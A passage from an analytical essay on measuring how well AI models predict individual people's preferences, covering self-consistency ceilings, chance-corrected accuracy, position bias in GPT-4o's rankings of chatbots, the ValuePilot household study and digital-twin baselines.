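If a person can't decide between two favourites, top-1 accuracy drops to 50% while rho is still 0.90. Top-weighted measures work best when a person orders only the bottom of the list at random, which leaves top-1 accuracy unaffected. The kidney studies can't show how common this is, because their participants compared only pairs. They do suggest that noise depends on how close the options are, and two excellent options can be as close as two poor ones.

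### Why self-consistency is not the ceiling

An AI may predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. When a person answers the same question twice, both answers contain noise, but an AI's prediction may contain none, so the only noise in that comparison may be in the person's answer.

Suppose a person prefers A to B and says so with probability 0.9 each time they are asked. Two independent answers agree if both are A or both are B, so the person's self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, or 82%. An AI that always predicts A matches the person's answer 90% of the time, which is the ceiling, the highest expected score any predictor could reach.

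The same 82% self-consistency can also occur with a lower ceiling. Suppose people answer 64% of the questions with complete certainty and toss a coin for the other 36%. Their two reports agree on all of the certain questions and, on average, half of the others, which makes 82%. The best possible AI would also match all of the certain answers and half of the coin tosses, so the ceiling is 82% too. The average agreement from a retest can't distinguish these two cases on its own.

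For rankings scored with tau, the ceiling lies between the self-consistency tau and its square root:

self-consistency ≤ ceiling ≤ √self-consistency

The lower limit holds because an AI could give each ranking as often as the person does. Its average tau would then equal the person's self-consistency, and the best single prediction must do at least as well as this average.

The upper limit on any fixed prediction's score is the square root of the person's self-consistency tau. To see why, each ranking can be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of options, with +1 if the ranking puts the pair in alphabetical order and −1 if not. Tau between two rankings is the average product of their entries. When the person's lists are averaged over many reports, a pair they always order the same way keeps its +1 or −1, while a pair they order at random averages 0. The self-consistency tau is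 the mean square of these averages. A fixed prediction's score is the mean product of its entries and these averages, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't exceed the square root of the averages' mean square.

The limits also hold for averages over many people, and similar arguments give the same limits for rho and top-1 accuracy.

| Self-consistency tau | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
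|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Where the ceiling falls within these limits depends on the noise. In the earlier example of a person who cares only about A and orders the other three options at random, self-consistency and the ceiling are both 0.50. If people instead have a definite order but answer carelessly 30% of the time, at random times, both of a person's reports are careful in 49% of cases. Self-consistency is then 0.49, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.70. If the same 30% of people are always careless, self-consistency and the ceiling are both 0.70.

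Researchers can raise the ceiling on an AI's measured accuracy by asking the person the same question several times. If a person reports their true preference 90% of the time and answers three times, the majority answer is right 97% of the time, so an AI that knows the preference will match the majority answer 97% of the time.

Other ceilings in the literature measure different things. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) compared language models with human ratings of how strongly phrases such as "a defined jawline" suggest a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They averaged about 17 people's ratings for each phrase and gender, then reported two figures that both concern the views of a group. The first is the highest correlation an ideal model could reach, which they calculated as the square root of the reliability of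 these averages. The second is how well a typical rater agreed with the others.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1% for predicting which of two AI-generated designs professional designers prefer. Designers ranked the outputs for each prompt once, so the figure reflects how much they agreed with one another. An AI that had learned one designer's taste could exceed this ceiling when predicting that designer's preferences, because a disagreement between two designers isn't noise if each would give the same answer again.

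### When the calculation fails

The limits assume that the two reports are independent and that the person's preferences stay the same between them. The reports are not independent if the person remembers their first answer and repeats it. If the person who reports a true preference 90% of the time does this on half of the retests, agreement rises from 82% to 91%. A researcher who treated the reports as independent would then calculate a ceiling of 95%, although an AI that knows the preference would still score 90%.

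Reports given minutes apart can make a person look more consistent than they are, even if they remember nothing, because a passing mood can affect both. A longer gap reduces the effects of memory and mood but leaves more time for real changes of view, which make the person's reports look noisier than they are. If everyone reports their view without error, but 10% change it before the retest, self-consistency is 90%. A perfect AI could still score 100% against the first answers, which is above even the square root of self-consistency, about 95%.

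An AI may also have information about the day a person answered. Park and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and their answers to other questions in the first wave, and asked it to predict their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. It got 72.8% of the first-wave answers right, but only 70.7% of the answers the same people gave two weeks later. When it was given only demographic facts, which hardly change in two weeks, it got about 60% right in both waves. The richer information must have included something specific to the first wave. This could be a temporary mood or an opinion that people later abandoned, and we can't tell which from the two scores.

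### Normalised accuracy

Many researchers put an AI's score in context by dividing it by people's self-consistency:

normalised accuracy = AI accuracy / self-consistency

Park and colleagues planned in advance to use normalised accuracy. When asked the General Social Survey questions again, participants gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the AI's accuracy of 72.8% by this figure gives a normalised accuracy of 0.92. An earlier version of the study became known for the figure 85%, which Toubia and colleagues quote. The revised version reports raw accuracy and self-consistency side by side and moves the ratio to an appendix.

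An AI with a normalised accuracy of 1 can still have room to improve. In the example with 82% self-consistency and a 90% ceiling, that AI is eight percentage points below the ceiling, and one that reaches the ceiling has a normalised accuracy of 1.10. For the General Social Survey, if reports were independent, the ceiling would be between 79.5% and 89.2%, so the AI's accuracy would be between 82% and 92% of the best possible.

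The ratio of an AI's score to people's self-consistency also depends on the measure used. With two options, an AI that is right 70% of the time has a tau of 0.40, and people who agree with themselves 82% of the time have a self-consistency tau of 0.64. The AI's normalised accuracy is therefore 0.85 (0.70/0.82), but the same ratio calculated with tau is 0.63 (0.40/0.64). The accuracy ratio is higher because both percentages include the 50% agreement expected by chance, whereas tau is zero at chance.

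This can make a weak result look strong. Toubia and colleagues report that their "digital twins", language models given a person's earlier answers, reached 88% of human self-consistency, while random guessing reached 72%. Subtracting the chance level from both the twins' score and the human score before dividing lowers the twins' result to 56%. Kirk and colleagues also compare an AI's predictions with human self-consistency in the chatbot experiment, so the same cautions apply.

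For correlations, there is a better-founded adjustment, which comes from the same Charles Spearman as rho. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the person's answers × reliability of the AI's answers)

On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the AI's predictions and people's answers. The correlation between people's first and second sets of answers was 0.76, and the correlation between two runs of the AI was nearly 1. The corrected correlation is 0.74, whereas dividing 0.64 by 0.76 would give 0.84. They note that accuracy has no such correction. Top-1 accuracy doesn't have one either, because the same level of self-consistency is compatible with different maximum accuracies.

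### What a stable answer means

A person can be highly self-consistent without having any preferences. Someone who always picks the option on the left will be perfectly consistent unless the researcher moves the options, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Someone who misreads a question in the same way twice, or gives the answer that sounds respectable both times, will also look reliable. Consistency doesn't show that an AI predicts people accurately, either. In two runs on the same 200 people, the AI simulations by Park and colleagues gave the same answer to 95% of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 80% for the people themselves.

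Some of what a retest counts as noise may matter to the person. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose a different one each time and still follow a consistent policy. Someone who keeps changing their answer may be taking a difficult decision seriously, while someone who has settled on a simple rule to get through the session will appear more stable. An AI trained to predict the most stable answers would learn that rule. To find out whether the person endorses it, researchers would have to show them their conflicting answers and ask which ones they stand by and why.

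## Experiments in which AI predicted people's rankings

In theory, the same prediction can score very differently on top-1 accuracy, tau and average overlap. Whether this happens in practice depends on the errors that real AIs make about real people. Two experiments offer evidence, because each scored the same predictions with more than one measure. They are PRISM-X, the chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues, and the household experiment in which Luo and colleagues tested their system, ValuePilot. In both, the results seem to differ a good deal between measures until the scores are corrected for chance.

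### The two prediction tasks

All four chatbots in PRISM-X were versions of Llama, Meta's open language model. The ordinary chatbot was Llama as Meta released it. The pooled chatbot had extra training on ratings that 1,500 people gave to AI replies in 2023. The personalised chatbot learned from the same ratings but also stored what was distinctive about each person, including the participant now talking to it. The prompted chatbot had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. Participants talked with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them.

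GPT-4o predicted these rankings under two main conditions. In the first, it read the participant's own four conversations. In the second, it received only the topic and the participant's profile, held four conversations while playing the participant, and then ranked the chatbots. The second condition is closer to how developers use simulated users, since they usually have no human conversations to give the model. It is also harder, because GPT-4o has to guess what the person would talk about as well as how they would judge the replies.

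The profile dated from 2023, two years before the rankings. The gap probably had little effect, since 92% of participants agreed that their old statement of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

In the household experiment, 40 people ranked four to six possible actions in each of 11 scenarios. In one, you have just poured the last of the orange juice on a hot day when you notice your flatmate looking at you. The options include pouring half for the flatmate, drinking it all and apologising later, and playing rock-paper-scissors for it.

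ValuePilot predicts these rankings in two steps. First, a small language model scores each action from −1 to 1 on the six values whose importance participants had rated. Luo and colleagues trained this model on about 10,000 scenarios and 83,000 actions that GPT-4 wrote and scored and people checked. A fixed formula then combines the scores with the person's ratings. Luo and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose language models on the same task, giving them definitions of the values, the person's ratings, and the ratings and rankings of two participants as examples.

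The design made people more predictable than they would be in daily life. Before ranking the actions, participants marked which values each action expressed, and they were meant to let their own value ratings guide the ranking. Someone who does this conscientiously will follow their ratings more closely than they would when choosing whether to drink a real glass of juice. Some scenarios also asked participants to imagine being someone else, such as a professional triathlete or a 30-year-old planning a camping trip with a wife and children. In those cases the reference ranking is the participant's guess about how they would act in that situation.

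### The chatbot scores

GPT-4o's mean tau was 0.22 and its top-1 accuracy was 40.1% when it read the participant's conversations. The scores fell to 0.11 and 32.3% when it held the conversations itself. Both tau values are clearly above chance, with 95% intervals of 0.20 to 0.25 and 0.09 to 0.14.

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. Correcting for this turns an accuracy of 40.1% into (40.1 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.20, which is slightly lower than a tau of 0.22. The last row of the table compares two judgments by the same person.

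| Prediction of the participant's ranking | Mean tau | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% | 0.10 |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% | 0.58 |

Tau and corrected top-1 accuracy are within 0.02 of each other in every row, though the formulas don't require this. If GPT-4o had often found the favourite but ordered the rest poorly, its corrected top-1 accuracy would have been well above its tau. On average, it was about as good at finding favourites as at ordering the chatbots in general, so a second measure adds little here.

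The agreement may not extend to longer lists. With four options, half of all pairs include the person's favourite, so tau depends heavily on where the AI ranks it. The share falls to a third with six options, the most that either experiment used, and to 4% with 50. On a list that long, an AI could do well on one measure and badly on the other without any unusual pattern of errors.

GPT-4o was judging different conversations in the second condition, so its lower scores there don't necessarily mean that it was a less accurate judge. As a simulated participant, it tended to bring up familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, while some real participants talked about abortion or immigration. It also agreed with the chatbots far more than people did, and the chatbots in turn gave it more specific and opinionated replies. In a further test, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's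 real opening message and let it continue the conversation, but tau stayed at about 0.1 and top-1 accuracy at about 32%.

The topic mattered in the second condition. Mean tau was 0.06 when participants could talk about anything, but 0.17 when they had to discuss something that reflected their values. A profile that includes a statement of values helps more in guessing a conversation related to values than one that could be about anything. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, its tau was about the same for all four kinds of topic.

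### The household scores

Luo and colleagues report average overlap (which they call OS-Sim) and first-choice (top-1) accuracy. ValuePilot scored 73.2% on OS-Sim and 46.1% on top-1 accuracy. GPT-5, the best of the seven language models, scored 69.2% and 38.0%.

The chance levels follow from the questionnaire. Four scenarios offer four actions, four offer five, and three offer six:

chance level of OS-Sim = (4 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.600 + 3 × 0.583) / 11 = 0.605

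chance level of first choice = (4 × 0.250 + 4 × 0.200 + 3 × 0.167) / 11 = 0.209

An AI that ordered the actions at random would therefore score 60.5% on OS-Sim and 20.9% on first choice. The table gives corrected scores for ValuePilot, GPT-5, and four versions of ValuePilot from which Luo and colleagues had removed a component.

| | OS-Sim | OS-Sim, corrected | First choice | First choice, corrected |
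|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot, complete | 73.2% | 0.32 | 46.1% | 0.32 |
| ValuePilot, scenario not weighted | 70.0% | 0.24 | 43.6% | 0.29 |
| ValuePilot, scores not adjusted to the person | 68.9% | 0.21 | 43.5% | 0.29 |
| ValuePilot, no value ratings | 61.1% | 0.02 | 31.8% | 0.14 |
| ValuePilot, actions only | 60.2% | −0.01 | 32.3% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 0.22 | 38.0% | 0.22 |
| Random order | 60.5% | 0 | 20.9% | 0 |

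The complete ValuePilot system scores about a third of the way from chance to perfect on both measures, and GPT-5 scores a little over a fifth of the way. Before the scores are corrected for chance, ValuePilot appears to be almost three quarters right on one measure and less than half right on the other.

The correction also matters for comparisons between experiments. GPT-4o found the favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, while GPT-5 found the favourite action 38.0% of the time. But GPT-5 usually had more options to choose from, and its corrected score is slightly higher, at 0.22 versus 0.20. Because the tasks were different, neither comparison shows which model understands people better.

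ValuePilot's lead on first choice is 8.13 percentage points (46.14% against 38.01%), a relative improvement of 21%. Luo and colleagues mistakenly call it a relative improvement of 8.13%. On OS-Sim, the lead is 3.93 points, or 6% in relative terms. Both relative figures depend on the chance level. After correction for chance, ValuePilot leads by 0.10 on both measures.

A lead like this also depends on how recent the comparison models are. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Luo and colleagues reported the same scores for ValuePilot but compared it with older language models. The best of these, GPT-4o-mini, scored 66.6% on OS-Sim and 34.8% on first choice. Between that version and the one from December, ValuePilot's corrected lead fell from 0.17 to 0.10 on OS-Sim and from 0.14 to 0.10 on first choice, only because the newer comparison models scored higher.

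### Why the household study preferred average overlap

Luo and colleagues chose OS-Sim over tau and rho because those two treat errors at the top and bottom of a list alike. They illustrate this with the same pair of errors as predictions 1 and 2 above. Of the three measures, only OS-Sim gives the two predictions different scores. They argue that mistakes at the top of the list have worse consequences because an assistant is more likely to carry out the actions ranked there.

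That is a reason to use a top-weighted measure, but not this one in particular. First-choice accuracy fits many of the scenarios better because the person will do only one of the things ranked. For example, they can't both share the last glass of juice and drink it alone.

The published margins of error show that OS-Sim does have a statistical advantage. Luo and colleagues report a plus-or-minus figure for each score but don't explain how they calculated it. The next table converts these margins to the corrected scale.

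| | ValuePilot | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Sim, corrected | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.10 |
| First choice, corrected | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the margins are standard errors and the two systems' errors are independent, the 3.93-point difference on OS-Sim is nearly five times its standard error. The 8.13-point difference on first choice is larger, but it is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

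Part of the reason is that top-1 accuracy records only a hit or a miss for each ranking, while OS-Sim uses the whole list. For random rankings of five options, the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.50 for top-1 accuracy and 0.35 for average overlap, so a study using top-1 accuracy needs about twice as many rankings to be equally precise. This difference is too small to explain margins that differ by a factor of three to five, so the published figures may also reflect something else, such as variation between repeated runs.

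### At chance on one measure only

OS-Sim and first-choice accuracy lead to different conclusions about two versions of ValuePilot, one with no value ratings and one with actions only. Both versions score almost exactly at chance on OS-Sim, which suggests that they can't predict people's rankings, although their uncorrected scores of 61.1% and 60.2% might look moderately good. But both pick the person's first choice about 32% of the time, compared with 20.9% by chance, which suggests that they have some predictive ability.

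This is surprising because average overlap gives more weight to first place than to any other. If an AI orders the rest of its list at random, its expected OS-Sim on this questionnaire is 25 to 31 points higher when it finds the favourite than when it misses it. Finding the favourite in 32% of cases and ordering the rest at random would therefore give an OS-Sim of about 64%. The two versions scored about three points less, so the rest of their lists must have been slightly worse than random.

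One possible explanation is that they favoured polarising actions, which many people would gladly do and others would never do. An AI that always ranks such an action first will correctly predict the favourite of a fair number of people. For everyone else, it will have put one of the worst options at the top, which lowers its OS-Sim score a lot but lowers its first-choice accuracy no more than any other wrong guess.

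It could also be luck. Both versions ignore the person's value ratings, so they give all 40 people the same order in each scenario, which makes only 11 different rankings. If 60% of participants share a favourite in one scenario, predicting that favourite correctly adds more than five percentage points to first-choice accuracy. The published margins for these two versions are all below one point, so they can't include the uncertainty from having so few scenarios.

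The choice of measure also affects how much of ValuePilot's success seems to come from knowing the person's values. On OS-Sim, adding the value ratings raises the corrected score from 0.02 to 0.32, so they account for nearly all of the success. On first choice, adding them raises the score from 0.14 to 0.32, so they account for a little over half.

Some of ValuePilot's advantage may come from tuning. Luo and colleagues set one weight in the formula to whatever gave the best agreement with human choices in their experiments. They also tried four methods of combining the six values into a ranking and used the best. The four methods scored between 67.1% and 73.2% on OS-Sim, a wider range than ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5. If they made these choices using the same 40 people, the system would probably score lower with new participants.

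### How good is the human baseline?

Kirk and colleagues use participants' self-consistency as a ceiling for GPT-4o. They measure it as the agreement between the ranking a participant gave in a trial and the one derived from their ratings straight afterwards, which had a tau of 0.57. When GPT-4o read the conversations, its tau was 39% of the participants' figure and its top-1 accuracy was 58% of theirs. Correcting both top-1 accuracies for chance lowers the 58% to 34%.

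This baseline differs from an ordinary retest in two ways that affect it in opposite directions. Participants gave both judgments within minutes of each other, so memory and mood could make them look more consistent than they would a week later.

But the two questions took different forms. A person may rank four chatbots with care and then move four sliders quickly, or give two chatbots the same rating. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from this difference in method, so people may be steadier in their rankings than 0.57 suggests. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

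The earlier formula applies only to two independent reports of the same kind, so it can't be used here to conclude that the ceiling lies between 0.57 and its square root, 0.75. The true ceiling could be below 0.57 if participants adjusted their ratings to fit the ranking they had just given, or above 0.75 if their rankings were reliable but their ratings were careless.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that a person's apparent favourite depends on how preference is measured. Participants also used sliders to say how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each chatbot. The chatbot with the highest bid also had the highest rating in 72.3% of cases, slightly more than the agreement between ratings and rankings. Behavioural signals, such as which chatbot a participant answered first, matched the participant's stated favourite much less often, in only about 30% to 39% of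 cases.

GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy of 40.1% therefore compares rather well with predictions from the participant's own behaviour. This may only be because the chatbot someone answers first is a poor predictor of the one they will like best, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o predicts people's preferences well.

The household study has no human baseline because participants ranked each set of actions only once. ValuePilot's 46.1% leaves much room for improvement if people would choose the same first action 90% of the time when asked again, but it may already be close to the limit if they would do so only half the time. Researchers could easily find out by sending the same 11 scenarios to the same people a few weeks later.

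### Did GPT-4o predict some people better than others?

Four-trial averages vary widely even under random guessing, so a researcher looking for real differences has to separate variation between people from variation across one person's trials. Kirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model that does this, although they used it to compare topics.

When GPT-4o read the conversations, the estimated variance of tau was 0.02 between participants and 0.24 within them. Random rankings of four options would also have a variance of 0.24. GPT-4o's average tau was above chance, but its score for one person varied from trial to trial as much as a random guesser's would.

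Differences between participants account for about 7% of the total variation. This is small, but with almost 500 participants, chance alone would rarely produce it, so GPT-4o probably predicts some people better than others. A variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, so for most participants its long-run tau would lie between −0.1 and 0.5.

The experiment can't reliably identify these people, because about three quarters of the variance in the four-trial averages is noise. It also can't explain the differences. Some participants may have written more informative profiles, while others may know their own preferences better or have common tastes.

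### A bias that agreement scores don't reveal

The researchers shuffled the positions of the four chatbots in every trial, so each position should hold the top-ranked chatbot about 25% of the time. The table shows how often each position did. The figures for GPT-4o in positions B and C are approximate, calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Ranked first by | Position A | Position B | Position C | Position D |
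|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 23.2% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 33.8% | 28% | 23% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 24% | 23% | 7.2% |

People slightly favoured the last position, while GPT-4o strongly favoured the first. When it held its own conversations, GPT-4o was more than six times as likely to choose the chatbot in position A as the one in position D. For reading and ranking conversations, it had been instructed not to let the order influence the result.

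Neither tau nor top-1 accuracy can reveal this bias. Because the order was random, a choice based on position matches the person's favourite about 25% of the time, the same as a blind guess. The bias and ignorance of the person both pull the two scores towards chance. Average overlap and rank-biased overlap (RBO) would have the same problem. To detect the bias, researchers have to count how often the AI ranks the item in each position first, which doesn't require human rankings.

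The scores also can't show how much position bias lowered accuracy. Suppose GPT-4o made each first choice either by judging the conversations and ignoring their position or by position alone. The choices based on judgement would be spread evenly over the four positions. Position D received only 15.0% of first choices in one condition and 7.2% in the other, so at most 60% and 29% of first choices could be based on judgement. The rest would be right only 25% of the time. To reach overall accuracies of 40.1% and 32.3%, GPT-4o would have to pick the person's favourite in at least half of the choices it based on judgement. This minimum is about the same in both conditions, so position bias could explain the whole difference in accuracy between them.

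That is an extreme assumption. Position may have affected only the order of chatbots that GPT-4o rated almost equally, in which case removing the bias would hardly improve its predictions. A simple test would be to give GPT-4o the same four conversations several times in different orders and average the places it gives each chatbot. If its agreement with participants rose sharply, GPT-4o could predict their preferences better than its original rankings showed.

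Shuffling keeps position bias from helping or harming any particular chatbot, though it doesn't remove the bias. With a fixed order, the bias could raise the agreement scores if the most popular chatbot always came first. The household questionnaire prints each list of actions in a single order. If the participants and the language models all saw that order, a shared tendency to favour the first action would count as agreement about values.

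PRISM-X simulated people with only one model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The model played each person from a written profile, a method Kirk and colleagues describe as widely used but relatively naive. A newer model, or one that had seen examples of the person's past choices, might show less position bias and score higher.

### Accurate about the group

GPT-4o was often wrong about individuals, but it came close to the preferences of the whole group. Kirk and colleagues fitted one Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and another to GPT-4o's. The model estimates each chatbot's "worth", the probability that it comes first. In the human rankings, the worths were 0.31 for the personalised chatbot, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the ordinary one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The correlation between the human and simulated worths was 0.99 when GPT-4o read the conversations and 0.98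 when it held its own conversations.

Averaging makes this possible because position bias helped each chatbot about equally often and many other errors cancelled out over 1,855 trials. This left the part of GPT-4o's judgment that most participants shared.

A correlation of 0.99 is less impressive when it is calculated from only four values. When GPT-4o read the conversations, it ranked the pooled chatbot above the personalised one, the reverse of the human order. Swapping the values 0.31 and 0.30 in the human results would still give a correlation of 0.99 with the original results. A developer using the simulation to find out whether personalised training was better than pooled training would have got the wrong answer, despite the almost perfect correlation.

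GPT-4o put all four chatbots in the human order when it held its own conversations, even though its individual scores were lower in that condition. When it started from the participant's opening message, the correlation was 0.95, but it swapped the ordinary and prompted chatbots. In these three conditions, then, predicting individuals more accurately didn't mean predicting the group's order more accurately.

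The first of these swaps is a minor error, since participants barely distinguished between the top two chatbots. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a participant would rank the personalised chatbot above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%). The preference for the personalised chatbot over the prompted one was much clearer, at 65%.

GPT-4o could predict that larger difference without knowing anything about a particular participant. People and GPT-4o were both more likely to rank a chatbot first if it gave longer and more specific replies, and to about the same extent. The pooled and personalised chatbots wrote the longest replies, and the prompted chatbot the shortest.

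## Comparisons with predictions that ignore the person

GPT-4o came close to the collective ranking in the chatbot experiment partly because most people like longer and more specific replies. Ranking such replies higher also raises its score on individual rankings, because one person's ranking usually has a lot in common with everyone else's. A score above chance shows that an AI can predict preferences to some extent, but it may be predicting only what most people prefer.

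### When people mostly agree

Suppose everyone who ranks five options puts A and B above C, and C above D and E. People then agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs and differ only on A against B and D against E. An AI that predicts the shared order and guesses the other two pairs at random gets nine pairs right on average, which gives an average tau of 0.8. An AI that also got both disputed pairs right for every person would score 1, while one that got both wrong for every person would still score 0.6.

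Predicting the generic ranking A B C D E for everybody gives the same average tau of 0.8 if people split evenly on both disputed pairs. Knowledge of the individual could improve scores on the other measures by more or less than it could improve tau. The table assumes that a person's preference in one disputed pair is unrelated to their preference in the other.

| | Random order | Generic ranking | Generic ranking, corrected for chance |
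|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rho | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average overlap | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 20% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Exact match | 0.8% | 25% | 0.24 |

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives a random order a score of zero. Top-1 accuracy leaves more room than tau to improve on the generic ranking here, because people disagree about the favourite. If they all preferred A and ordered the other four options at random, the generic ranking would have a top-1 accuracy of 100% and an average tau of 0.4.

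To measure knowledge of the individual, the zero has to be the generic ranking:

individual score = (AI's score − generic ranking's score) / (ceiling − generic ranking's score)

If people answer without noise, the ceiling is 1, and an AI with a tau of 0.9 in the example has an individual score of 0.5.

The worths that Kirk and colleagues estimated in the chatbot experiment allow a rough comparison, because they imply how often people prefer each chatbot to each of the others. Someone who predicted the group's order in every trial would identify the favourite about 31% of the time and have a mean tau of about 0.17. GPT-4o scored 32.3% and 0.11 when it held its own conversations, so a fixed list would have done about as well at identifying favourites and better at ordering the chatbots. But the list has the advantage of being based on people's rankings of these four chatbots, and GPT-4o never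 saw those rankings.

GPT-4o beat the fixed list when it read the participant's conversations, scoring 40.1% and 0.22. But those conversations differed from trial to trial, and a chatbot that is good on average can give a poor reply. GPT-4o may have beaten the list by noticing poor replies that any reader would notice. A better generic ranking for this condition would come from other people who read the same four conversations and ranked the chatbots.

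### How hard popularity is to beat

Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, collected 44,226 decisions from 8,167 Xbox players, who read AI-generated stories and chose what should happen next, usually from four options. OpenAI's GPT-5 received each player's earlier choices and predicted the last fifth. It was right 34.2% of the time, while predicting the most popular option each time was right 36.4% of the time.

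Matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method that learns from patterns in who chose what, reached 37.7%. It was the only one of the three to benefit from the player's history, by little more than a percentage point. Players' tastes in stories may hardly differ, or the histories may have been too short to reveal the differences, since the average player tried 1.4 games and made about five decisions in each playthrough.

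Personal taste was easier to find in the shopping data used by *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026). For each of 200 users, several programs ranked one item the user had chosen against 99 they had not. A random order scores about 0.5 on this test. Matrix factorisation scored 0.806 and a simple popularity ranking 0.697, which suggests that the data contained individual preferences. A language model using a written profile of each user scored only 0.542 with item titles and 0.510 with item descriptions, so it had learned neither those preferences nor what was popular. The paper attributes this to the model's training, which used only items that users had already chosen and so included no examples of a bad match.

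### What a long personal record adds

Digital twins, language models that answer as a particular person, get much more information than this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the participants of the Twin-2K-500 survey to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no information about the person.

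They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale, as in the Twin-2K-500 retest. For each outcome, they also correlated the predictions with the answers across people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrected for chance | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.32 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.32 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.28 | 0.080 |
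| Random answers | 0.629 | 0 | 0.001 |

Measured by accuracy, the model without personal information achieves 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers, and the difference between the full record and the demographics could be due to chance. Measured by correlation, the full record is clearly better than the demographics, although its correlation of 0.197 is still low. The correlation without personal information is above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.

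Accuracy and correlation disagree because accuracy depends on how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation depends on whether the predictions capture differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only the demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given the full record might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the models are equally accurate, but only the one with the full record predicts which person feels less in control. In the actual results for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

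The twins also differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.252 away from the person's own answers, but only 0.175 away from those of the model given no personal information and 0.132 away from those of the model given demographics.

Some narrowing is sensible when an AI is unsure. To minimise squared error, the spread of its predictions should equal the spread of people's answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, which here means about a fifth of the spread of people's answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) re-analysed the data in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and found that the twins' answers typically varied 63% as much as people's. That is less than in a real population, but more than the twins' weak correlation with individuals' answers justified. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised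 the figure to 93%, but the resulting twins were worse at telling people apart.

Ahn and colleagues compared the twins with a baseline that predicted, for every question, that each person would give the average answer of the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the baseline scored 76.9 and the twins 75.8. The baseline also beat the language model by 1.3 to 2.9 points in the three other datasets they tested. One was the Twin-2K-500 retest, where the baseline reached 92.6% of people's self-consistency and the twins 89.0%. The twins' high normalised accuracy in that study is therefore no evidence that they captured anything specific to the individual.

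The average has an unfair advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins did not have. But to claim that an AI has captured individuals, a researcher still has to show that it beats the average. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported this baseline.

They then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving how far each person departs from the average. In the retest, 61% of the variance in these departures was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from some people giving higher or lower answers in general, and the other 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions.

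This division matters because a ranking already removes a person's general tendency to rate things high or low. Two people with the same tastes produce the same ranking even if one rates everything higher. People's rankings differ because they react differently to particular options. The twins recovered about a tenth of the part due to these reactions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

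The personal records contained more information about how people depart from the average than the twins recovered. In the 19 new studies, the twins explained 4.4% of the variance in these departures. A simple statistical model explained 9.0% using the same records, though it could also learn from other people's answers to each question. The twins did best when the record was closely related to the question. In the retest data, the question-specific reactions they recovered made up 13.4% of the variance in people's departures from the average on ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4% on 29 questions from other tasks.

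### Across people and within one person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* correlates answers across people, one outcome at a time. A researcher can also correlate answers across questions, one person at a time, to measure how well the AI predicts what that person rates high and what they rate low. In the table, three people rate three dishes, and each cell gives the person's own rating followed by the AI's prediction.

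| | Dish A | Dish B | Dish C | Correlation within the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9, predicted 8 | 5, predicted 4 | 1, predicted 2 | 0.98 |
| Person 2 | 8, predicted 9 | 4, predicted 5 | 2, predicted 1 | 0.98 |
| Person 3 | 7, predicted 8 | 6, predicted 5 | 3, predicted 2 | 0.96 |
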